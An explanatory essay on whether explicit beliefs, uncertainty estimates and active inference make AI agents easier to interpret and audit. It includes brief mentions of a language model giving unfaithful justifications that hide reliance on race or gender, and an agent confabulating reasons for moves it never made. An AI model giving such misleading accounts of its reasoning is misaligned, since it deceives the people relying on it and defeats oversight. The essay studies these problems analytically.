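# Do explicit beliefs and uncertainty estimates make AI agents more interpretable?

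## What is an explicit belief, and what would make an agent more interpretable?

An AI agent is a program that observes an environment and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. It may steer a robot through an office building, play a text adventure or book a journey for somebody. It rarely observes everything that matters to its choices. The robot, for example, cannot see round the next corner, so it has to act on an estimate of what is there. Some agents store that estimate separately, with a number or label for their confidence in it, and an engineer can print out and read both. In other agents, the estimate exists only in the internal activity of a neural network, as thousands of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning.

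Some researchers hold that agents are easier to understand and audit when their estimates can be read directly. This claim comes mainly from work on active inference, a framework in which an agent both updates its beliefs and chooses its actions by minimising a quantity called free energy. Critics reply that a learned model stays opaque whatever its variables are called, and that a system's reported confidence often differs from its actual reliability. The disagreement cannot be settled without clearer definitions of "belief" and "interpretable".

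An explicit belief represents the ways the world might be, and how likely the agent considers each one, in a form that an observer can read without first decoding a neural network. Decision theory provides the clearest example.

### The belief state

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) presents to AI researchers a framework from operations research, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent receives observations but never sees the state of the world itself. The model specifies the possible states, actions and observations, and the reward for each action in each state. It also specifies the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a takes the world from state s to state s′, and the probability O(s′, a, o) that the agent then observes o.

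Kaelbling and colleagues divide the agent into two parts. A state estimator maintains the belief state b, a probability distribution over the possible states given everything the agent has observed and done. A policy then maps the belief state to an action. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state s′:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

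The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A corridor of four squares illustrates the update. The third square is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. Moves succeed nine times in ten and otherwise go in the opposite direction. An agent that starts with a one-third chance of being in each ordinary square, moves east and does not see the goal should now assign probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 to squares one, two and four. After another move east without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent has learned that it is probably in square four, even though it has seen only squares that look alike.

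An agent needs to keep the whole distribution over states, not just the likeliest state, because when it is lost it should sometimes stop and look for a landmark, and a single best guess doesn't show that it is lost. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that once the agent has correctly computed this distribution, its belief state, no further detail of its history would add information about the present state.

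### The tiger problem

In their best-known example, an agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward scores +10, opening the tiger's door scores −100, and listening scores −1. When the agent listens, it hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time and behind the wrong door the other 15%.

The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. One sound from the left raises this belief to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. If p is the belief, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p).

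| Sounds heard | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| One, from the left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Two, both from the left | 0.97 | about +6.7 |

Listening gives a reward of −1, so for an agent with one decision left, opening is the better choice once p exceeds 0.90. When the agent has many decisions left and discounts later rewards, the best policy is to listen until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other, then open the opposite door.

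The agent's belief explains both why it waits and why it then acts. After the first sound, it gives a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, but it keeps listening. Its best guess alone, "tiger on the left", would not explain the delay, because that guess is the same before and after the second sound. The belief also helps us predict how the agent will respond to later sounds. If the second sound had come from the right, the belief would have dropped back to 0.5 and the agent would have kept listening.

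To predict the agent's action, however, an observer needs to know the payoffs and the time remaining as well as the belief. An optimal agent with exactly two decisions left listens first, whatever it believes. Opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door again, so if the agent opened one immediately, its best last move would be to listen, with no chance to use what it heard. It does better to listen first and then open a door with more evidence. An agent with a belief of 0.97 may therefore open a door in one situation and listen in another.

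### Doubt about the world and doubt about the model

The 0.97 measures only the agent's uncertainty about where the tiger is. The calculation takes the agent's model of the world as given, including the 85% and the assumption that the tiger stays put while the agent listens. Kaelbling and colleagues explicitly assume a complete and correct model from the outset, and they note that the belief state gives the true probabilities because the state estimator uses such a model.

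The best policy depends heavily on the accuracy of listening. When the accuracy is lowered to 65%, the agent should wait until it has heard five more sounds from one side than from the other, instead of two. An agent unsure of its own hearing would also need a distribution over possible accuracies, which the belief state doesn't include unless the designer adds accuracy to the quantities the agent estimates.

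An agent is calibrated if about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true, and likewise at other confidence levels. The tiger agent is calibrated automatically when its model is correct, because across many games in which it reaches 0.97 for one side, the tiger is on that side about 97% of the time. Calibration is no longer guaranteed if the model is wrong, and a reader can't tell this from the printed number.

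### Three things that go by the name

In the tiger problem, anyone who reads "tiger on the left: 0.85" knows what the agent is uncertain about, because the designer chose and named the possible states before the agent ran. Belief-desire-intention software, an early agent design that borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human practical reasoning, also has named beliefs. Its agents keep them in a database that a programmer can inspect, along with the goals they have adopted and the plans they have committed to. These beliefs usually carry no probabilities, so the agent cannot represent how confident it is in each one. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a similar problem in planners that mark each fact true, false or unknown. An agent fairly sure of the combination to a lock might sensibly try it before looking for better information, but such a planner cannot represent "fairly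 sure".

Other agents learn their variables. Suppose a network compresses each camera image into thirty numbers and keeps a mean and a variance for each. These numbers are latent variables, which a model infers and never observes directly. An observer can print the distribution over them but may not know what the seventeenth number represents, since no designer chose it. The distribution is therefore only partly an explicit belief, because an observer can read how uncertain the agent is but not what it is uncertain about.

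In the third version, agents that run on large language models express their beliefs in ordinary language. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains a pair of models to play text adventures. One maintains a set of short claims about the game world and labels each on a seven-step scale: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful, unknown. The other chooses the next action from the goal, the claims and the latest observation, without the history of the game. The designers still partly determine the vocabulary by specifying slots that every belief must fill, such as the agent's location and what it is carrying. Leaving out the slots lowered performance only slightly.

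Sentences are the easiest of the three to read, but also the least constrained. Singh and colleagues describe their claims as an approximation of a belief state, which is fair, because a list of sentences doesn't have to be consistent. A probability distribution has to add up to 1, so it cannot put 0.8 on the tiger being on the left and 0.6 on its being on the right. But a model writing sentences could label "the key is in the kitchen" almost certain and "the key is in the cellar" probable. Part of the training reward penalises logical inconsistency between one belief and the next, which discourages such errors but does not rule them out.

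### Agents that expose no belief

Policies at the other end map observations to actions with nothing readable in between. The simplest uses only the latest observation, so it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. A network with memory can do far better, and its activations may well contain something that works like a belief, but reading it requires a decoder.

The usual decoder is a probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from a network's internal activations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a probe can learn to predict the wrong thing. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that seemed to detect whether a language model took a sentence to be true. Their data contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations, accuracy on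 a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently picked up some property that correlated with truth in the original data, and the risk of such errors is the best reason for wanting beliefs that need no decoding.

An agent without an explicit belief can still be easy to understand. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the tiger policy can be turned into a small diagram with a handful of nodes. The agent keeps a pointer to its current node, performs the action written there and follows the arrow for whatever it hears. It behaves exactly as before without calculating any probabilities, and the diagram amounts to the rule about hearing two more sounds from one side than the other. For a problem this small, the rule is arguably clearer than the belief.

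A list of an agent's stored beliefs also doesn't include everything the agent in effect believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a chess computer whose many specific strategies almost always lead it to bring its queen out early, though its program contains neither that instruction nor anything that quickly implies it. An auditor who read the whole program would miss the habit but would notice it after watching a few games.

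### What "interpretable" has to mean

One branch of research defines interpretability by what a human observer can infer from an agent's behaviour. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*. An office robot is legible if its movements reveal whether it is fetching coffee or mail, explicable if they fit what the observer expects, and predictable if she can anticipate the rest of its route. In their formulation, the observer also assigns some probability to all of her ideas about the robot being wrong. A robot could do well on all of these measures even if no one could read anything inside it.

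Some systems act first and supply a reason afterward. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that interviews job candidates and justifies its recommendations. The model might rely on race or gender but cite something else, and they point to evidence that such unfaithful justifications are easy to produce. The tiger agent's belief, by contrast, exists before the action, and the policy computes the action from it. This makes explicit beliefs attractive, but not every system that prints a belief is built to use it this way.

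The claim that explicit beliefs and uncertainty estimates make agents more interpretable combines at least five conditions. This division is the reference's own.

1. An observer can read the belief. A distribution over a million states is open to inspection in principle, but no human will get through it.
2. The belief means what it seems to mean. A variable with the name "tiger on the left" has to track the tiger, and not something that merely went along with the tiger during training.
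3. Its uncertainty is reliable, so that 0.97 deserves more trust than 0.85, and about as much more as the numbers suggest.
4. The agent acts on it. In the tiger problem this holds by construction. The action model in Agent-BRACE also receives the latest observation, and could in principle choose from that and ignore the claims.
5. People understand it. Someone who sees "85% sure" may well take it as a signal to go ahead, and with these payoffs that would be a mistake.

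An agent can meet some of these conditions and fail others. The closest parallel in the literature is Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed test for whether something inside a language model counts as a belief. Its criteria are accuracy on questions where the model ought to know the answer, coherence across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the representation helps determine the output. Use is nearly the same as the fourth condition, and the other three criteria relate to the second and third. Both their criteria and the conditions here can be met to different degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein also ask that a representation be useful to whoever is interpreting the model, but they have no other counterpart to the fifth condition. Whether people actually understand what they read has to be tested in experiments with people.

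## Why should explicit beliefs make an agent easier to inspect?

The fullest case for explicit beliefs comes from active inference, which began in theoretical neurobiology as an account of how brains perceive and act. An active inference agent contains a generative model, which describes how hidden states of the world change and produce observations. The agent uses this model to form beliefs and score possible plans. An auditor with access to the program can therefore read what the agent believed before an action, which outcomes it was seeking and how it ranked its possible plans.

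### The parts of the model

In its simplest form, the model is a POMDP like the one in the tiger problem, but without a reward function. Researchers label its parameters with letters:

- A, the likelihood, gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state.
- B, the transition parameter, gives the probability that an action takes the world from one state to another.
- C, the preference parameter, is a probability distribution over observations, with high values for the ones the agent should seek and low values for the ones it should avoid.
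- D, the initial belief, gives the probability of each state before the agent has observed anything.

A and B correspond to the observation and transition probabilities in the tiger problem, and C replaces the reward. Some models also have a parameter E, a standing bias towards certain plans that works like a habit.

### Updating the belief

When an observation o arrives, the agent looks for the belief Q(s) over hidden states that has the lowest variational free energy:

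$$F = D_{KL}\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\big[\log P(o \mid s)\big]$$

Here P(s) is the belief before the observation, and P(o | s) comes from A. The first term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new belief has moved from the old one. The second term lowers F when the new belief gives more probability to states in which the observation was likely. The belief with the lowest F therefore fits the evidence without moving further from the old belief than the evidence requires.

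In the tiger problem, this gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. After one sound from the left, F is 1.49 bits if the belief stays at 0.5 and 1.23 bits if it rises to 1. F is lowest, at 1.00 bit, when the belief is 0.85.

In a small model, minimising free energy gives the same posterior as Bayes' rule. The posterior is the probability distribution over hidden states after the agent has taken the observation into account. Minimising free energy is more useful in large models, where Bayes' rule requires a sum over too many states. The program can search a restricted family of distributions for the one with the lowest free energy, in which case an auditor reads an approximation to the posterior.

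### Scoring the plans

To choose between plans, the agent needs a score for observations it has not made yet. This is the expected free energy, G, which Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, write for a plan π as

$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}\big[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(o \mid C)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[P(o \mid s)]\big]$$

The first term, risk, is the distance between the observations the agent predicts under the plan and the ones it prefers. The second term, ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about what the agent would observe in each state. Rearranging the formula gives a version that is easier to interpret:

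$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\big[\log P(o \mid C)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\Big[D_{KL}\big[Q(s \mid o, \pi)\,\|\,Q(s \mid \pi)\big]\Big]$$

The first term measures how poorly the predicted observations match the agent's preferences. The second is the expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects the observation to change its belief. Lower scores are better, so a plan can score well either by leading to preferred observations or by reducing uncertainty. The agent chooses a plan with probability proportional to E(π) × 2^(−G(π)).

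### Why the agent goes to the cue first

In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) apply this to a small T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and either arrangement is equally likely. The agent makes two moves and plans only one move ahead. It can go left, right or down to a cue, where an arrow points to the cheese. If it enters an arm on its first move, it must stay there and gets the same observation again on its second.

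Wilson and colleagues give the agent a preference for cheese and an aversion to shocks, but don't give numerical values. For illustration, suppose C assigns a probability of 0.64 to cheese, 0.04 to a shock and 0.16 to each of the two arrows. Cheese is then two bits better than an arrow, and a shock is two bits worse. The scores for the first move are as follows.

| First move | Predicted observation | Cost under the preferences | Expected information gain | Expected free energy |
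|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Cheese or shock, 0.5 each | 2.64 | 0 | 2.64 |
| Right | Cheese or shock, 0.5 each | 2.64 | 0 | 2.64 |
| Cue | Left or right arrow, 0.5 each | 2.64 | 1 | 1.64 |

Without habits, the agent goes to the cue with probability 0.5 and to each arm with probability 0.25. An auditor who wants to know why it goes to the cue should look at the expected information gain, because the moves score equally on preferences. The gain is one bit because the initial belief, D, is split evenly between two possibilities and the arrow shows which is true.

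If the arrow points right, the agent's belief that the cheese is on the right rises to 1, and no move offers any further information. Going right then scores 0.64, staying at the cue 2.64 and going left 4.64. The agent chooses the lowest score and goes right, this time because of its preferences.

The numbers show that the agent visited the cue for the information itself. It planned only one move ahead, so it never considered what it would do after seeing the arrow. It would still go to the cue first if C gave all four observations the same probability and it therefore had no preference for cheese. Most people who watched the agent would probably say, mistakenly, that it visited the cue in order to find the cheese.

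An auditor can also use the model to work out what the agent would have done under a different belief. Had the agent been 90% sure that the cheese was on the right, going right would have scored 1.04 and the cue 2.17, so it would have skipped the cue. With these preferences, the agent switches when it is about 72% sure. This is more useful than a report of the belief alone, because it shows how far the belief would have to change before the action did.

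### What the advocates claim

From examples like this, Wilson and colleagues conclude that active inference agents are explainable by construction. An observer can follow a chain from the updated belief through the scoring of plans to the action. They add that odd behaviour in such an agent must come from mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in the model, and never from the decision rule, because the agent always minimises expected free energy. If that is right, an auditor knows where to look, though an agent that approximates its posterior could also go wrong because the approximation is poor.

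The maze is a favourable case because Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs about it by hand to match the real maze. The beliefs therefore mean what they seem to mean, and the probabilities are correct. The simulation measures the agent's control over its future observations, which is 1 bit at the start, about 1.58 bits after a visit to the cue and 0 in a trap. Nobody tested whether access to the numbers helped an observer understand the agent better.

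Even here, a variable can have an exact role in a calculation without having an obvious meaning. The model's three hidden states are named State 1, State 2 and State 3, and readers need the paper's explanation to know that State 1 covers both arms of the maze, because the agent can do nothing useful after entering either.

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) write in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* that committing to a generative model, "at one level", "dissolves the explainability problem", because it gives direct access to the agent's beliefs and how it updates them. The factors in the model have explicit labels, so a reader can see from the model's structure what each contributes. They argue that most machine learning systems do not represent uncertainty about their own parameters and so cannot report how confident they are in a decision.

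Their own proposal concerns an agent that monitors itself. It has three layers:

1. The lowest layer infers the state of the world and selects actions.
2. The middle layer takes the lowest layer's beliefs as its data and controls attention, for instance by changing how much weight an observation gets.
3. The top layer infers where the agent's attention is directed.

The higher layers make inferences about the agent's inferences, so the agent could report its own state and the reasons for its decisions. Albarracin and colleagues suggest that a large language model could put these reports into ordinary language.

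The paper describes this architecture but includes no experiment with it. The argument also applies only to readers who are "fluent in the operation of such models", and few of the doctors, bank customers and regulators who might want an explanation are. A language model might describe the agent's beliefs to the others, but Albarracin and colleagues call language models black boxes. The description could differ from the agent's actual belief, and the user would have to check the generative model to find out.

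All seven authors list an affiliation with VERSES, a company developing active inference, and two of them, Mahault Albarracin and Karl Friston, also co-wrote the T-maze paper. These ties are a reason to look for evidence from other groups, though they don't make the argument wrong.

### An agent that explains its own moves

Parr and Pezzulo did simulate an agent that reports its reasons. It solves a similar T-maze and is then told to explain either its first or second move. In their main example, it goes to the cue, learns that the reward is on the right and goes there. Asked about the first move, it answers that it did not know where the reward was, so it explored by going to the cue. Asked about the second, it answers that it knew where the reward was and went to get it. Both answers agree with the beliefs the program recorded at the time.

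However, the agent produces these answers by inferring a reason from its moves, not by looking up its old beliefs. An upper level of its generative model contains a set of possible reasons, each of which predicts certain moves. If the first move was to the cue, the model fills the gaps in a ready-made sentence with "did not know", "explored" and "the cue". It also treats a move that ends at the reward as evidence that the agent knew where the reward was, so an agent that got there by a lucky guess would presumably claim to have known.

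Parr and Pezzulo then asked for an explanation from an agent that had never been through the maze, and it gave one. It first claimed to have gone straight to the reward on the left without knowing that the reward was there, which made little sense. When asked again, it had its first answer to use as evidence, and it said that it had guessed wrong. This second story was consistent but entirely invented. The model had no way to answer "I don't know", and Parr and Pezzulo suggest adding that option.

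They conclude that all such explanation is a form of confabulation, constrained to varying degrees by data. Albarracin and colleagues' proposal combines access to an agent's beliefs with the agent's account of itself, but the experiment separates the two. When the agent that had never run the maze was questioned, its stored beliefs showed that it was uncertain what moves it had made. An auditor who read those beliefs would have known not to trust its answer. The beliefs were more reliable here than the agent's account of itself, even though both came from the same explicit model.

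### Explicit world models in AI safety

Some AI safety researchers also want explicit models because they hope to check what a powerful system is likely to do before it acts.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI, which would answer questions and have no goals of its own. It has two components. A world model generates theories about the causes of the observed data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then uses the theories to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X:

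$$P(Y \mid X, \text{data}) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid \text{data})\, P(Y \mid X, T)$$

A theory gets more weight the better it fits the data and the shorter it is. Its prior probability falls exponentially with its length, so if two theories fit equally well and one takes ten more bits to write down, the longer one gets about a thousandth of the other's weight.

The sum prevents overconfidence when plausible theories disagree. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one predicts that an action will cause harm and the other predicts that it won't. Ordinary training can settle on either theory, and a system that settles on the second will confidently call the action safe. Scientist AI would report a probability of harm of about 0.5, and a guardrail built on it would block the action. The tiger agent's belief covers only uncertainty about the state of the world, while Scientist AI's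 estimate also covers uncertainty about which theory is correct.

Bengio and colleagues also want people to be able to question the system's answers step by step. The theories would consist of logical statements, in natural or formal language, linked as causes and effects. A statement's truth would be a latent variable, separate from the fact that somebody said it, because people can lie or be mistaken.

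Most of this remains a plan. The sum is intractable to calculate exactly, so a neural network would approximate it. Researchers had tried the relevant methods only in narrow domains, on theories short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models to generate, and Bengio and colleagues say that whether the methods can be scaled up remains to be shown. They argue that more computing power would bring the estimates closer to the correct probabilities. However, a network that computes the right probability could still be hard to understand.

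*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with a world model, a safety specification that defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification or bounds the probability that it won't. The AI system can remain a black box, but the world model should ideally be interpretable, because people have to trust it. It should also represent its own uncertainty. The explicit world model makes it easier to check what the agent will do, but it doesn't reveal why the agent does it.

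The framework grades ways of building world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no world model, and Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator. At Level 2, a machine-learned system generates causal models, and people test whether the system gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. At Level 3, human experts fully audit the causal models. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws, and Level 5 needs no world model because it requires safety in every possible world. An explicit model ranks low on this scale unless people have examined its contents.

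Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability may conflict with accuracy, because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would probably be too complex to understand. They suggest that the world model could instead list a range of things people might do, and the AI would have to be safe under all of them. They also show how doubt about the model weakens a guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 0.37 after a thousand steps.

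*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority and notes that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

### Can beliefs and preferences explain an action?

The active inference case assumes that a belief and a preference can together explain an action, but many different pairs explain the same action. A robot that will spend up to 0.8 units of battery power to check a shelf for a parcel might assign a probability of 0.8 to the parcel being there and value it at 1, or assign a probability of 0.4 and value it at 2. The expected value is 0.8 in both cases, so the robot makes the same choice.

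The same thing can happen with any number of possible states, because the ranking of the actions doesn't change if we multiply the payoffs in one state by some factor, divide that state's probability by the same factor and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. We can sometimes tell the robots apart by giving them another choice. Offered a fixed prize for betting correctly either on the parcel or on a fair coin, the robot with a belief of 0.8 would bet on the parcel and the robot with a belief of 0.4 would bet on the coin. This only works if the prize is worth the same to the robot whether or not the parcel is there, and an ordinary log of a robot's behaviour is unlikely to contain such a test.

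The T-maze has the same problem. An agent can be certain that the cheese is on the right but have preferences that assign 0.45 to each arrow and only 0.05 each to cheese and shock. The cue now scores 1.15, lower than the right arm's 4.32, so this agent also goes to the cue first, although it has nothing to learn there.

A proof by Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, makes the difficulty more serious. They show that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent under some implicit model of predictions and preferences. Reinforcement learning agents learn or plan to maximise a numerical reward. The main assumption is that a detailed enough description of the environment determines what the agent observes and does. Their analysis explicitly leaves out the agent's internal representations.

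Da Costa and colleagues present this as a strength because it lets researchers compare very different agents in one language. But it also means that a description in terms of beliefs and preferences can fit an agent that stores neither. If we can describe a neural network's behaviour as active inference, we have learned nothing about whether its internal workings are readable.

In their example, one arm of a T-maze pays $1,000 and the other costs $1,000. The active inference agent goes to the cue and then to the money. A plain reward maximiser has no preference between the first moves, since each has an expected reward of zero. But if the designers charge it $1 for staying in the middle and raise the loss from $1,000 to $1,001, it behaves exactly like the active inference agent.

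The two active inference agents also go to the cue first for different reasons, even though their mazes are similar. Wilson and colleagues' agent goes there for information. In Da Costa and colleagues' maze, an agent can leave either arm after entering it, and what it finds there reveals where the money is. The arms are therefore as informative as the cue, and the agent chooses the cue because it carries less risk.

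Advocates can reasonably reply that the ambiguity arises when an observer has to infer beliefs and preferences from behaviour, whereas an auditor can read them directly in an explicit agent. The robot's memory contains either 0.8 or 0.4, and the scores in the T-maze show whether information or risk decided the move. The auditor can also change the stored belief, leave the preferences alone and see whether the agent's choice changes as the model predicts. If the agent really computes its actions from these numbers, the equivalence result doesn't prevent the auditor from identifying its beliefs and preferences.

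This reply works only if the number stored as a belief functions as a belief. Suppose that engineers adjusted both the probability and the value of the parcel until the robot behaved as they wanted. Either pair would have produced that behavior, so the number labeled "probability of parcel" might not match how often the parcel is there. The engineers can detect this error by counting how often the robot finds a parcel, but no observation can show in the same way that a preference is wrong. The difficulty grows in deep active inference, where neural networks learn parts of the model.

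Habits complicate the explanation further. Suppose the T-maze agent has a parameter E that gives a prior weight of 0.6 to going right and 0.2 to each of the other moves. With the original scores, the probability of going right rises to 0.5, and the probability of going to the cue falls to 0.33. The agent is most likely to gamble on the right arm, even though the cue is at least as good when judged by its beliefs and preferences. An auditor who read only A, B, C and D would give the wrong explanation. Reading E as well would fix this, and E is as readable as the rest, but a display of "what the agent believes and wants" would leave it out.

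### Preferences written as probabilities

Active inference represents preferences as prior probabilities over observations, which seems to blur the difference between believing something will happen and wanting it to happen. In ordinary language, a person can expect a shock without wanting one. Parr and Pezzulo, however, say that an outcome is rewarding because the agent anticipates it and acts to make it happen. For example, a mouse's model might assign a high prior probability to finding cheese, since mice behave in ways that lead them to cheese.

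Wilson and colleagues argue that active inference preserves the distinction between belief and desire. They follow a philosophical tradition, associated with Hume, in which a belief is supposed to fit the world and a desire is supposed to make the world fit it. In their agent, the posterior over hidden states serves as belief and the prior over observations serves as desire. They acknowledge that some researchers disagree and would treat both as a single class of expectations.

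The T-maze largely supports Wilson and colleagues. Before its first move, the agent predicts cheese with a probability of 0.5 if it goes left, while its preferences assign cheese a probability of 0.64. If it goes left and gets a shock, it becomes certain that it is in the trap with the shock and predicts more shocks, but its preference for cheese stays at 0.64. Only the prediction changes with evidence, so an engineer can tell the two numbers apart by their role in the program.

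A less expert reader could easily mistake a preference such as "Cheese: 0.64" for a forecast and conclude that the agent was too optimistic. The size of the number is also hard to interpret. It matters only relative to the other preferences and the information on offer, because the expected free energy adds preferences and information together in the same units. With the values used here, the agent would accept an observation up to one bit worse to gain one bit of information. An auditor can work this out from C, but would not see it at a glance.

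Some versions of the theory also separate preferences from predictions less cleanly. Da Costa and colleagues define preferences over hidden states as well as observations, and their preference model uses the same likelihood, A, as their predictive model. If an engineer corrects the agent's beliefs about how reliable its sensors are, its preferred observations change too. Da Costa and colleagues also note that an agent can learn its preference model. If it learned only by counting its observations, an agent that had received many shocks would assign them a high prior probability and treat them as something to seek.

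## Do the variables still have a meaning once the model is learned?

An auditor of the T-maze agent knows what its hidden states mean because Wilson and colleagues wrote the model by hand. Few real tasks are small enough to model by hand. When neural networks learn the model from sensor readings or camera images, nobody has decided what the hidden states stand for, even though the agent still has a posterior, a likelihood and preferences, and may still score plans by expected free energy.

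### Why designers stop writing models by hand

A hand-written model can grow exponentially with the number of facts it covers. Suppose a warehouse robot tracks ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether a door is open. These facts have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A full transition table for one action needs a probability for every pair of combinations, or about a million entries. Twenty facts give about a million combinations and a trillion entries.

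Designers can shrink the tables when each fact depends on only a few others. If each of the twenty facts depends on three, 320 entries per action are enough. But an exact belief may still need a probability for each of the million combinations, because observations can link facts that were independent. Suppose a robot hears a noise from behind one of two doors. If it then finds nothing behind the right door, it should raise its estimate that something is behind the left one.

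The number of possible plans also grows quickly with their length. In *On Predictive Planning and Counterfactual Learning in Active Inference*, Paul, Isomura and Razi (2024) tested agents in a maze with 900 positions, where the best route takes 47 steps. With four possible moves at each step, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ sequences of that length. Their planning agent used dynamic programming, which reuses the scores of later moves instead of scoring every sequence from scratch, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. It learned the maze within ten episodes. The number of possible plans therefore doesn't by itself make neural networks necessary.

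A position in a maze is also easy to name, but the states behind a stream of camera images are hard even to list. *Deep Active Inference for Autonomous Robot Navigation* (Çatal, Wauthier and colleagues, 2020) gives this difficulty as the reason for letting the agent learn its own states. The reason is good, but a designer who could not specify the states in advance will often be unable to tell an auditor what the learned ones mean.

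### Inside a deep active inference agent

Deep active inference replaces the hand-written tables with neural networks. *Deep Active Inference* (Ueltzhöffer, 2018) applies it to a standard problem in which a small car has to climb out of a valley. The engine is too weak for the car to drive straight up the right-hand slope, so it must first back up the left-hand slope to gain momentum. The agent receives a slightly noisy reading of its position, a second signal that depends on position in a more complicated way, and a reading of its throttle. It isn't given its velocity and has to infer it from successive readings.

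Ten latent variables represent the state of the world, and the networks have four jobs:

- The posterior network takes the previous state and the new readings, and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each latent variable. This is the agent's belief.
- The transition network predicts the next values of the same variables before the new readings arrive.
- The likelihood network turns the latent variables into predicted readings.
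- The action network turns them into a throttle setting.

Only the first latent variable has a meaning that Ueltzhöffer chose. He connected it directly to the position reading because the agent's goal, to be at a certain point on the right-hand slope for the last ten of thirty steps, had to apply to one of its variables. The design doesn't determine which of the other nine variables represent velocity, or whether any one of them represents it alone.

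In the T-maze, an auditor could read a score for each plan and see why the agent chose one over another. Ueltzhöffer's agent doesn't compare plans when it acts, because training has already built the choice of action into its action network. Even someone who understood all ten variables would therefore find no record of the alternatives.

*Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference* (Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that drives a similar car using four learned latent variables. The agent imagines 100 possible futures for each plan and still scores the plan by how far those futures are from the preferred state and how uncertain they are. In one version, the car starts with a random velocity. After a single observation the agent can't tell how fast it is moving, so its imagined futures for driving straight at the hill vary widely, and some fail. An auditor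 can see this variation and understand why a cautious agent backs up first, without knowing what any of the four variables means. The auditor also needs to know how heavily the agent weighs uncertainty, because with a different setting and the same beliefs it drives straight at the hill.

The preferences, however, no longer had labels. The researchers drove the car up the hill themselves, recorded the agent's latent state at the end and made that its preferred state. The agent's goal is therefore four numbers that nobody could recognise as "the top of the hill" without knowing where they came from, whereas anyone who read C in the T-maze could see that the agent preferred cheese to shocks.

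Çatal, Wauthier and colleagues scaled this approach up to a wheeled robot. They recorded two hours of camera images while driving it along the aisles of a warehouse laboratory, and trained a model with 128 latent variables. Its belief at each step consists of 256 numbers, a mean and a spread for each variable. The preferred state came from a demonstration of driving down the middle of an aisle.

| | T-maze | Valley car, 10 variables | Valley car, 4 variables | Warehouse robot |
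|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the states | The designers defined all three | The designer fixed one, position | None fixed | None fixed |
| Preferences | Over named observations | A target for the position variable | A recorded latent state | Recorded latent states |
| Scores for plans | Yes | No | Yes, from imagined futures | Yes, from imagined futures |

The robot's likelihood network can turn a latent state into a picture, which a plain policy network cannot do. Çatal and colleagues used this to show the preferred view down the aisle and the views that the robot expected if it always turned left, always turned right or always drove straight. Such pictures are probably the best explanation this kind of agent can give to a non-expert, but they are incomplete. The robot measures its distance from the preferred state in the 128 latent variables and not in the pictures, so two states could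 look almost the same when drawn and get different scores.

This arrangement is not specific to active inference. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning agent, also has a posterior that uses the latest observation, a prior that predicts the latent state without it, and a decoder that reconstructs what the agent observed. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) classifies DreamerV3 as a task-specific model because it also learns from reward. Its latent state is about as readable as the robot's. If having a posterior made the robot explainable, it would make DreamerV3 explainable too, but few people would describe DreamerV3 as explainable by construction.

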